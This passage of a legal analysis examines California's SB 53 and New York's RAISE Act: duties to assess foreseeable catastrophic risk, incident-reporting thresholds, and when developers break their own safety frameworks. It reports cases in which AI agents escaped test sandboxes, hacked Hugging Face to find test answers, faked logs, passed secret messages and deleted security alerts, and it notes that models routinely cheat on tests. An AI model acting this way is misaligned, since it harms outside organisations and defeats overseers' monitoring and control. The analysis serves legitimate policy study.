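The due-care reading would also restore something lawmakers in both states gave up. The table compares the enacted laws with three earlier texts. The July 2025 column shows SB 53 with the amendments Wiener agreed to at the 16 July committee hearing.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Original RAISE Act (signed 2025, since replaced) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted | RAISE Act, final |
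|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | "Reasonable care" | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Findings only | Findings only | Findings only |
| Order to assess before release | Yes | Implied by the release ban | No | No | No |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Level of detail in the framework or protocol | Enough for a third party to check compliance | "In detail" for the testing procedure | "Specific detail" | Not stated | "In detail" |
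| Test records that others could replicate | Yes | Yes | No, but developers had to disclose how reproducible their assessments were | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | Yearly from 2030 | No | No |

SB 1047 applied its standard of care to the assessment itself. A developer's protocol had to identify a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. In judging reasonable care, courts were to consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers with comparably powerful models, and the "quality and rigor" of the developer's investigation and management of the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. SB 53 contains no equivalent list. Under SB 1047, a court looking at Fenwick's afternoon exam could have asked whether the exam was rigorous and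 what rival companies did instead.

SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether their own standard was too low. Each year, a senior officer would have had to sign a statement that included an assessment of the risk that following the developer's protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a similar requirement.

The central rule of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, was that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The act did not use the words "reasonable care". The ban implied a duty to assess, because a company cannot know without investigating whether a release would create such a risk. A court rather than the developer would have made the final decision about which risks were unreasonable.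 The act also specified what the testing procedure had to address, including whether someone could make the model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software.

New York's legislative history is better evidence than California's, because courts are wary of drawing conclusions from failed bills such as SB 1047. New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases was part of a signed statute until the legislature removed it in 2026. Courts normally presume that a legislature that removes words from a statute means to change the law, so a judge who read an unreasonable-risk test back into the RAISE Act would be undoing that change.

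Even in July 2025, when its duties were at their heaviest, SB 53 mentioned due care only in its findings, in almost the same words as the enacted law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that Wiener ended one social-media message about the new version with "No liability". The July text's disclosure requirements were much more demanding than the enacted law's. A developer's transparency report had to explain why the evidence supported its conclusions, how it decided to deploy, and what limitations the assessments had. The enacted law requires only the four summaries. The additional explanations would not have required Fenwick to do more than its exam, but the company would have had to state publicly what the exam could not show.

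The audit that lawmakers added in July and later dropped would not have tested whether an assessment was good enough either. The auditor was to report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance. An auditor who thought Fenwick's exam worthless would not have had to say so, as long as the protocol clearly promised an exam and the company had held one. The committee argued for the audit by comparing developers to students who grade their own exams, but under its amendment developers would still have written the protocol they were audited against.

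(The same July analysis credits New York's original act with an audit requirement, but the version that the legislature passed has none. The committee's footnote links to an earlier print of the bill, which may explain the mistake.)

### Standards and best practices

The first of the ten topics requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If this obliged every developer to adopt the best available methods, the laws would set a real, external standard of assessment that rose as the field improved.

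The wording does not go that far. A developer could describe its approach as reviewing new standards each year and adopting those it considers suitable. It could probably even say that it has found none suitable so far. That would be harder to defend than silence about third parties, because the word "incorporating" implies that some standards do end up in the framework. SB 1047 was more direct, but it required only that a developer "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

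Elsewhere, SB 53 only encourages developers to match best practice in their transparency reports. That clause covers disclosures, not methods of assessment, so it does not settle what "incorporating" means. But it would be odd for one subdivision to require best practice in the assessment when another makes it voluntary in the report on that assessment. The RAISE Act omits the clause, which removes this argument in New York but adds no duty.

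It is also unclear what a developer could incorporate. General standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, deal mostly with organizational processes and do not specify how to test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. "Industry-consensus best practices" might fill the gap, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the laws bind the same companies whose practices form the consensus. If one leading developer refuses to run costly laboratory trials, it is hard to say that the industry has reached a consensus in favor of them.

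The clause matters most when a developer promises to follow a named standard, because the promise becomes part of the framework and the duty to comply covers it. If Fenwick writes that it "conducts all biological evaluations according to" a particular published protocol, skipping a step of that protocol is a violation that the attorney general can penalize. Saying instead that its evaluations are "informed by" the protocol would leave almost nothing to violate, so the vaguer wording carries less legal exposure, at least in California.

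California is preparing to write its own standards. SB 813, one of the state's two AI auditing statutes of 2026, creates a commission to publish criteria for assessing AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which describes the bill as it stood in July. The commission was to issue minimum standards for checking whether a system met existing state law, and advanced standards that reflected emerging best practice. The advanced standards were to address foreseeable risks and the adequacy of measures against them, which is close to the subject SB 53 leaves open. But they would not automatically bind frontier developers. A state standard is neither national nor international, so the incorporation clause would cover it only if it became an industry consensus. The July version also ruled out liability based solely on failure to follow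 one of the commission's standards.

### What "in detail" adds in New York

In New York's version of the framework duty, "in detail" modifies "describes", so the description must be detailed. Fenwick could comply by giving a precise account of its afternoon-long exam, including the number of questions, the topics, the pass mark and the staff responsible, without making the exam any more thorough.

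California's legislators considered similar wording but dropped it. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required a protocol written "in specific detail", but by September the bill required developers to explain only how each "approaches" the listed topics. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, three industry groups that still opposed the bill, thanked lawmakers for changing "the level of detail required".

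The level of detail matters because developers must follow what they write. A California framework might state that Fenwick "uses a range of evaluations to assess biological capabilities", and almost any test would satisfy that sentence. A New York framework has to identify the evaluations, and the company must then carry out each one it identifies. Requiring detail therefore binds a developer more tightly to its own standard without raising that standard. It could even lower the standard a little, since a cautious lawyer might advise Fenwick to promise in detail only the tests it is certain to complete.

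New York's use of "handles" where California uses "approaches" may also affect the standard. A company can have an approach to a problem it has not yet dealt with, such as a plan to develop tests for loss of control next year. To describe how it handles the problem, it would seem to need a practice already in place. If a court accepted that distinction, a New York framework could not consist only of intentions, and New York's minimum would be slightly higher than California's.

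New York also has an agency that could make these words more precise. Section 1429 lets the DFS office adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Requiring a detailed description to name each test and the result that would trigger further action would fit comfortably within that power. The office probably could not require every developer to run a laboratory trial with novices, because that would create a duty to assess in a particular way, and the extra requirements that the section mentions all concern information. No California agency has even the narrower power. SB 53 authorizes Cal OES to adopt regulations only on which federal rules can stand in for the state's own, so the attorney general would have to argue, and the courts decide, what a "compliant" framework means there.

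## Must a developer look for risks that no one has yet identified?

A developer has to look for unidentified risks only to a limited extent. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks, which both acts limit to "foreseeable and material" risks from three kinds of conduct by a model: helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, and evading control. The acts don't cover any other kind of danger, even one the developer foresees. Within the three kinds, a developer probably has to look beyond the dangers it already knows about, but the acts let it decide how.

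Neither act requires a developer to list all the ways it can think of in which its model could fail, as engineers usually do when they start assessing the safety of an aircraft or a chemical plant. The framework must include thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", but the developer chooses the capabilities. However, the three kinds of conduct in the definition describe what a model does, not how it comes to do it. The definition therefore covers new routes to the listed harms, such as a model evading control in a way nobody had thought of, provided that the risk was foreseeable.

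### What counts as foreseeable and material

A foreseeable risk could be one that the developer itself foresaw, or one that a competent developer in its position would have foreseen. Suppose Fenwick AI, the invented company from the earlier examples, runs thousands of AI agents at once. Nobody there has considered that the agents might cooperate to escape, although outside researchers have published warnings about it. Fenwick would have to assess that risk only under the second reading.

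US courts usually apply a test like the competent-developer one. In negligence cases they ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated, and they expect specialists to know what others in their field know. They also tend to ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. So Fenwick could not excuse itself by showing that nobody had predicted which of its servers the agents would exploit.

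SB 53 and the RAISE Act are not negligence laws, but their wording also suggests that a risk can count even if the developer has not identified it. The definition of catastrophic risk uses "foreseeable", not "foreseen" or "known". The drafters used different language when they wanted a duty to depend on what a developer actually knows. For example, California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from "discovering" it. And if only risks the developer had foreseen counted, a company could reduce its duties by not looking for risks.

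California's legislative findings make it very hard for a developer to call some dangers unforeseeable. In AGORA's copy of the text, finding (j) names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and attributes the risks to malfunctions as well as malicious use. The matching finding in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves out these examples.

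A competent-developer test implies that developers must do some searching for unidentified risks. If competent developers let testers explore each new model without a fixed checklist, a court could treat any risk that such exploration would have found as foreseeable, even for a company that skipped it. The test would not cover a danger that no competent search would have found.

The risks a developer can foresee also change as others report their accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organizations' systems, Anthropic's Kyla Guru told a legislative hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript. Since these disclosures, no frontier developer can plausibly call that kind of accident unforeseeable.

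"Material" probably sets a minimum probability. The definition already specifies how bad the harm must be, so the word would add little if it referred only to severity. Neither act gives a number. A one-in-a-billion chance of 60 deaths is very likely immaterial, and a one-in-a-hundred chance is very likely material. Between those extremes, a court could accept a lower probability for a larger harm because, according to the findings, care should be proportionate to the scale of the risk. A developer has no estimate to start from when nobody has studied a danger, so it has to do part of the assessment to learn whether the risk is material.

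Even under a competent-developer test, the attorney general cannot sue a company simply for missing a risk. The state would have to argue that a framework without a protocol for some foreseeable catastrophic risk does not comply. That argument is strong if the framework ignores loss of control altogether, but weak if the framework addresses loss of control and misses one way it could happen.

The ban on false statements might cover more cases. If Fenwick wrongly announces that its new model poses no catastrophic risk, it can argue in its defense that it spoke in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that never looked for the risk would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

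### Clauses that reach new failures

The framework's clause on internal use comes closest to requiring a search for unidentified risks. It covers the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" of any kind, by any method. To write a protocol for this, a developer has to consider how its models might defeat its logs, access limits and monitors. The framework must also describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, and a developer that does not monitor its agents would have little to describe.

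The clause on updates is weaker. A framework must include "any criteria that trigger updates", which probably allows a developer to have no criteria and rely on its annual review. Suppose Fenwick reviews its framework in January and in February discovers a kind of failure that the framework does not mention. Unless it has promised to act on unexpected results, it could wait eleven months before reviewing the framework again.

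### What developers must report

Incident reports can tell the state about dangers that a developer's assessments missed. Both legislatures gave this as a reason for requiring them: the reports are supposed to help the government if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them, that leads to death or bodily injury;
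2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the fourth category, deception, can apply before anyone is harmed. Theft of a model's weights is not reportable if nobody is hurt. A loss of control that damages only property is not reportable either, unless the damage reaches the catastrophic level.

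| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | Cal OES | DFS office |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same |

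New York's "reasonable belief" wording makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by putting off deciding whether an incident qualifies. Suppose Fenwick's engineers find strong evidence on a Monday morning that a model has falsified its logs in a dangerous way, and its lawyers take three weeks to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. The New York report would probably be due that Thursday morning. In California, Fenwick could argue that it only discovered the incident when the lawyers finished.

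The reports can be very short. Both states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in is a revealing test of these rules. It happened while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed unauthorized messages and internet access by agents in late May. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident. It fixed some weaknesses, rebuilt the affected system and let the evaluations resume.

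Within days the agents had regained internet access and broken into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after its own monitoring raised an alert, and disclosed its role the next day. The agents had obtained some private data, but nobody was injured and the known financial losses were small.

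### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Jonathan Snow, Cal OES's deputy director for homeland security, told the hearing on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, responded by listing the requirements as computing power, spending, and either 50 deaths or injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Neither mentioned deception in that exchange, though Cal OES may have considered that category in private. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), had also described the reporting duty as if it covered only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

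In July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three harm-based categories did not apply. They found each condition of the fourth category uncertain and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

The first question is whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But they might just have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

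Later evidence makes deception considerably more likely. In September, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying a log is a deceptive technique in the ordinary sense and interferes directly with monitoring. The statute's word "techniques" also suggests that a court could look at what the model did without deciding what it intended.

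The behavior must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had set out to measure hacking in a contained environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. A hacking test does not exempt every kind of deception that happens during it, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If Fenwick tested whether a model would tamper with its logs when given the chance, tampering in that test would be exempt.

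According to Arnold and Llerena, the hardest condition to meet is that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes it potentially more dangerous, and they considered this incident, which caused limited losses and no injuries, far from mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

But the clause requires only increased risk, so the small losses do not settle whether the incident qualifies. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents, without proper safeguards, can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That is close to two of the listed kinds of conduct: unsupervised cyberattacks and evading control. The case is weaker on scale. Intruders who controlled a platform from which many companies download AI models could plausibly cause enormous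 damage, but it is unclear how close these agents came to being able to do so.

Based on the facts public by September, the incident probably met the conditions about deception and evaluations, but it is unclear whether it met the one about increased risk. Snow's answer was therefore too definite. If the duty applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report to California was due by 4 August. New York's act was not yet in force. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation into the hack.

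Arnold and Llerena also object that, under this category, a developer has to know whether a model was deceptive, and whether the incident shows increased risk, before it has any duty to report. Often nobody can answer those questions without the kind of information that reports are meant to produce.

### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

Researchers and policy analysts had warned of such incidents for years, although many people dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist, according to Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). There were also more specific precedents. In April, according to KQED, a researcher gave an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model the task of escaping from an isolated system and sending a message. The model did so, then went further than asked and reached the wider internet. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused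 by one of its models* (2026) notes that, a day before OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, it described how another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub.

The best evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the incident is that its own staff saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, when they were supposed to do neither. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand how significant the communication was. This may explain why the evaluations resumed, but it is a weak argument that the danger was unforeseeable, because the law generally treats what employees learn in their work as known to the company.

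OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). That may well be true, but an unprecedented event can still be foreseeable if specialists expected something of its kind. By early July, a competent developer with OpenAI's information would very likely have foreseen that agents might escape again and attack outside systems.

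It is harder to establish how much OpenAI knew. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's account of what happened in May.

The statutes cover only a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe, so foreseeing a break-in is not quite enough. The risk of catastrophe was probably foreseeable too, because OpenAI was running models with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards, and it could not choose what they attacked once they were outside its network. It is less certain that the risk was large enough to be material, and a court that gave more weight to the modest losses might decide that it was not.

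### Should the framework or a summary have covered it?

If the risk met the legal definition, OpenAI's framework needed protocols to address it. The clause on internal use applies most directly, because the agents circumvented the company's controls. A company that sets many agents to work on its own computers is using them in the ordinary sense of the word, even if it is testing them. OpenAI could object that testing is part of "development", which the definition of catastrophic risk lists separately from "use". But if tests were excluded, the clause would not cover the setting where developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

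A framework that covered the topic might still have missed this failure. For example, it could have included a sound procedure for assessing whether one agent might escape but nothing about agents that cooperate. The acts do not clearly require a developer to anticipate every such variation.

An internal-use summary at the end of June could have warned Cal OES before the break-in, but only if OpenAI had connected the signs from May with a catastrophic risk. The summary would then have included the assessment. OpenAI describes what happened in May as one team's observation, and a summary does not have to include an observation that nobody has assessed.

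OpenAI's investigation after the incident, by contrast, examined why the models misbehaved and what safeguards internal work now needs, so it very likely counts as an assessment of risk from internal use and belongs in a later summary. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot check whether one includes it. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal, Snow answered that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but did not say whether it had received any reports.

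### Should more incidents be reportable?

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A narrow threshold is reasonable because models often misbehave in tests. Before the break-in, METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every attempt, the few important reports would be hard to find. Ziosi and colleagues expect serious incidents to become more frequent and say California still has to decide how to sort the reports.

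A broad duty could also discourage testing. If every alarming result creates a legal deadline and a possible penalty, a company has a reason to run less demanding tests. OpenAI's John Lindsay said at the August hearing that the lesson of the incident was safer testing, "not less testing". The public also learned a great deal without a mandatory report. Bauer-Kahan, a critic of the threshold, said the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than what the state would get under SB 53.

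However, voluntary disclosure works only when the company chooses to disclose. In early September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. In August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that even OpenAI wanted SB 53 amended to expand its safeguards.

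Arnold and Llerena argue that under the current threshold, the government mostly receives reports of disasters it would have heard about anyway. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. More generally, they would require reports of events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security.

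They also suggest ways to reduce the burden of reporting. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, which companies might anonymize and combine. During an emergency, a developer could send a simple notice and provide the details once the problem was under control. Agencies could adjust the categories by rule as they learned which events mattered. Cal OES currently has no such power, and the DFS office could not use its rulemaking power to rewrite the RAISE Act's definition of a critical safety incident.

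These proposals answer most of the case for a narrow threshold, at least for the most serious events. A rule requiring a short notice whenever a model got into an outsider's systems without permission would have produced only a handful of reports in 2026, based on what was public by early September. Those reports would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, the three cases Anthropic found, similar incidents at Meta and the hijacked German website. A duty to report every instance of "unexpected behavior" would be much harder to manage, because people who test frontier models see unexpected behavior every day.

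## When does a developer break its own framework?

A large developer breaks its framework when it fails to do something it promised there, even if the failure is unintentional and harms no one. It can usually avoid a violation by changing the promise first. Whether it has committed a violation therefore depends largely on which of its documents is the legal framework and how a court would read an unclear sentence in it. A dispute over an OpenAI model raised both questions within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect.

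### Four grounds for a penalty

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own published safety policy mostly risked bad publicity. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks or face a penalty. The penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) lists this violation separately from three others: failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, and failing to report an incident. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act lists the same four violations.

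Suppose again that Fenwick AI's framework promises a month-long laboratory trial before every release. If Fenwick skips the trial and admits it, it has broken its framework but hasn't lied. If it skips the trial and announces that it "completed all testing required by our framework", it has also made a false statement. If it runs the trial and reports that the model gave novices no useful help, even though novices who used it did twice as well as those who didn't, it has followed the testing procedure but lied about the result.

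A statement can be misleading without being false. If Fenwick had replaced the trial with a short exam, "We tested the model's biological abilities before release" would be literally true, but a reader who knew the framework would assume that the trial had taken place. The statement must also be *materially* false or misleading. Neither act defines "materially" in this context, but in other areas of law a fact is usually material if it would matter to a reasonable person's judgment. Getting the date of the trial wrong by a day would not be material.

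### What good faith excuses

A false statement is exempt from the ban only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable. An executive who sincerely believes that the trial took place, but never checked, meets only the first requirement.

This defense does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the exemption begins "This subdivision does not apply to a statement", and that subdivision contains only the bans on false statements, while the duty to comply with the framework is in a different one. The penalty clause lists the two grounds separately and adds no defense. New York's act has the same structure.

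Suppose a contractor forges records of a trial Fenwick had promised to run, and Fenwick, after careful checks, tells the public that the trial took place. The false statement is exempt, but Fenwick still released the model without the trial. A court could consider the company's honesty when setting the penalty, but it would have little basis for finding no violation.

Good faith can also matter if the framework itself calls for judgment. OpenAI, for example, says in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it will work with outside evaluators if "we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing". If OpenAI honestly decides that a deployment doesn't warrant deeper testing, it complies with that sentence, even if most experts would disagree. A developer that wants protection for honest mistakes can therefore write this kind of discretion into its framework.

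### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). "High" is a capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

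OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High capability because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's indicator levels on all three of its hacking benchmarks. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

A table in the Preparedness Framework lists the capability, associated risk and safeguards for each threshold. Most of the safeguards for High cybersecurity capability concern people who might misuse the model or steal its weights, but one concerns the model itself and requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and a misaligned model that is good at hacking might disable the controls on it. GPT-5.3-Codex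 showed the relevant skill in one of the simulated attacks, when it found a key in a log and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off.

The table's risk column attaches a condition to models that could bypass OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring: "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The safeguards column has no such condition. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack.

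The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating alone made the misalignment safeguards compulsory. The group alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them and had therefore broken promises that SB 53 made binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

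OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required the safeguards only if a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. OpenAI had already explained this in a note in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to state the intended meaning more explicitly in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, responded that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

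### Who had the better reading?

The framework's layout favors the Midas Project's reading. The threshold column describes what triggers the safeguards, and it doesn't mention autonomy. The risk column explains why the safeguards matter. In a second table, the framework also proposes a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in *any* category. If the cybersecurity safeguard also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little to that proposal, and courts generally prefer a reading that gives every provision an effect.

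OpenAI has two good counterarguments. First, the framework labels the second table's entries "potential" responses, so the purpose of the cybersecurity row could be to make one of them firm. Second, under the framework, OpenAI should choose safeguards by working out how the associated risk could arise, and the only risk in the cybersecurity row that involves a misaligned model depends on long-range autonomy.

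The ambiguity predates February 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from April 2025, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. A footnote added that long-range autonomy might also be necessary, and that "it's not clear". The reviewer distrusted OpenAI and had no reason to favor the company. The Midas Project probably has the better reading, but Calvin was too confident.

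Even on OpenAI's reading, it is uncertain whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. It did not apply the same caution to autonomy, and its framework did not clearly require it to.

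If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI's failure may have been mostly one of documentation. The framework lists several claims that can show a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI could have put its evidence on autonomy into a safeguards report and had its internal Safety Advisory Group assess it. Instead, it treated the lack of demonstrated autonomy as a reason not to need such safeguards. It could not easily have relied on its monitoring of internal use, because it conceded in the system card that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

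The dispute has not produced a court ruling. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

### How a court might read an unclear framework

When a contract is ambiguous and nothing else settles its meaning, California courts interpret it against the party that caused the uncertainty. If courts applied this rule to a framework, it would favor the state, because the developer wrote the framework. It would also discourage developers from writing sentences that their lawyers could interpret differently from the public.

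But a framework isn't a contract, and the attorney general would be seeking a penalty. Courts often resolve doubts about penalties in the defendant's favor, because people should have fair warning of what the law forbids. That argument is weaker than usual here because OpenAI wrote the sentence itself and could have clarified it before releasing the model. California's liberal-construction clause also helps the state, although it applies to the act and not directly to a company's framework.

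A court would probably first ask how an informed reader would have understood the whole document when OpenAI published it. OpenAI's note of 5 February would carry little weight, because the company wrote it for the release in question. Internal records from 2025 showing that staff already applied the autonomy condition would be much better evidence. If the meaning was still unclear, the court would likely resolve the doubt against the developer but impose a modest penalty.

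OpenAI would be safer against an accusation that it made a false statement. Its claim that it complied might be wrong, but it had published its reading of the framework and its reasons, and an outside critic had noticed the same ambiguity ten months earlier. A court could therefore find the statement honest and reasonable and still find that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework.

A court can read a sentence against its drafter only when the sentence has two competing meanings. If a developer vaguely promises "appropriate" safeguards, the court has no stricter second meaning to choose.

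### Which document binds?

The penalty clause applies to a developer's "own frontier AI framework", and both leading laboratories now keep a separate document for that purpose. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plans, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said this document would serve for SB 53, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company will use separate documents where legal requirements go beyond the policy or differ from it.

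OpenAI did the same five months later. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, states that it is the company's framework under SB 53. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. In February, by Nolan's account, OpenAI had disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant, but not whether SB 53 made it binding. It could now also argue that SB 53 does not make the Preparedness Framework binding.

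A developer's label may not settle whether a document counts as a framework. Both acts define a framework by its function, and a detailed voluntary policy fits the definition. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI's two documents together are its framework, especially as OpenAI writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers of the new document to an appendix of the old one.

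A developer probably must obey only the framework it publishes to comply with the acts, along with any passages from its other safety policies that the framework clearly incorporates. The acts require "a" framework, not every safety policy a developer writes. If a court made all of those policies binding, companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing voluntary ones.

The ban on false statements also covers statements outside the designated document. Suppose Fenwick promises in a voluntary policy to stop training if its safeguards fall behind, then secretly abandons the promise but leaves the policy on its website. It has probably made a misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk, and it can hardly claim good faith. But neither act requires a developer to keep a promise made only in a voluntary policy, so Fenwick can continue training without violating them if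 it deletes the promise and announces that it has done so.

Other laws may also apply. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a coalition of state attorneys general said OpenAI's actions may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such laws do not depend on which document a company has designated as its framework.

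### Weakening a framework lawfully

The acts require a developer to justify any material change to its framework, but they set no test for the justification. A developer may therefore remove a promise from its binding framework for almost any reason it is willing to publish. "The trial costs too much" or "our competitors don't do this" would be enough, provided it was the real reason. A false reason could count as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

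An amended framework must still cover the ten topics and contain real protocols. A change also doesn't excuse earlier conduct, so if Fenwick skips its trial in June and deletes the promise in July, the June violation stands. And a framework can restrict its own amendment. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to presenting material updates to a board committee for oversight, so skipping that step would violate the framework.

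The same limits raise the question of whether OpenAI's February note explained the Preparedness Framework or changed it. The note was only an explanation if the framework already had the meaning that OpenAI gave it. If the safeguards had been unconditional, the note described a weaker rule, which OpenAI could adopt only by modifying the framework. A paragraph in a system card would not be enough, because SB 53 requires the developer to publish the modified framework itself.

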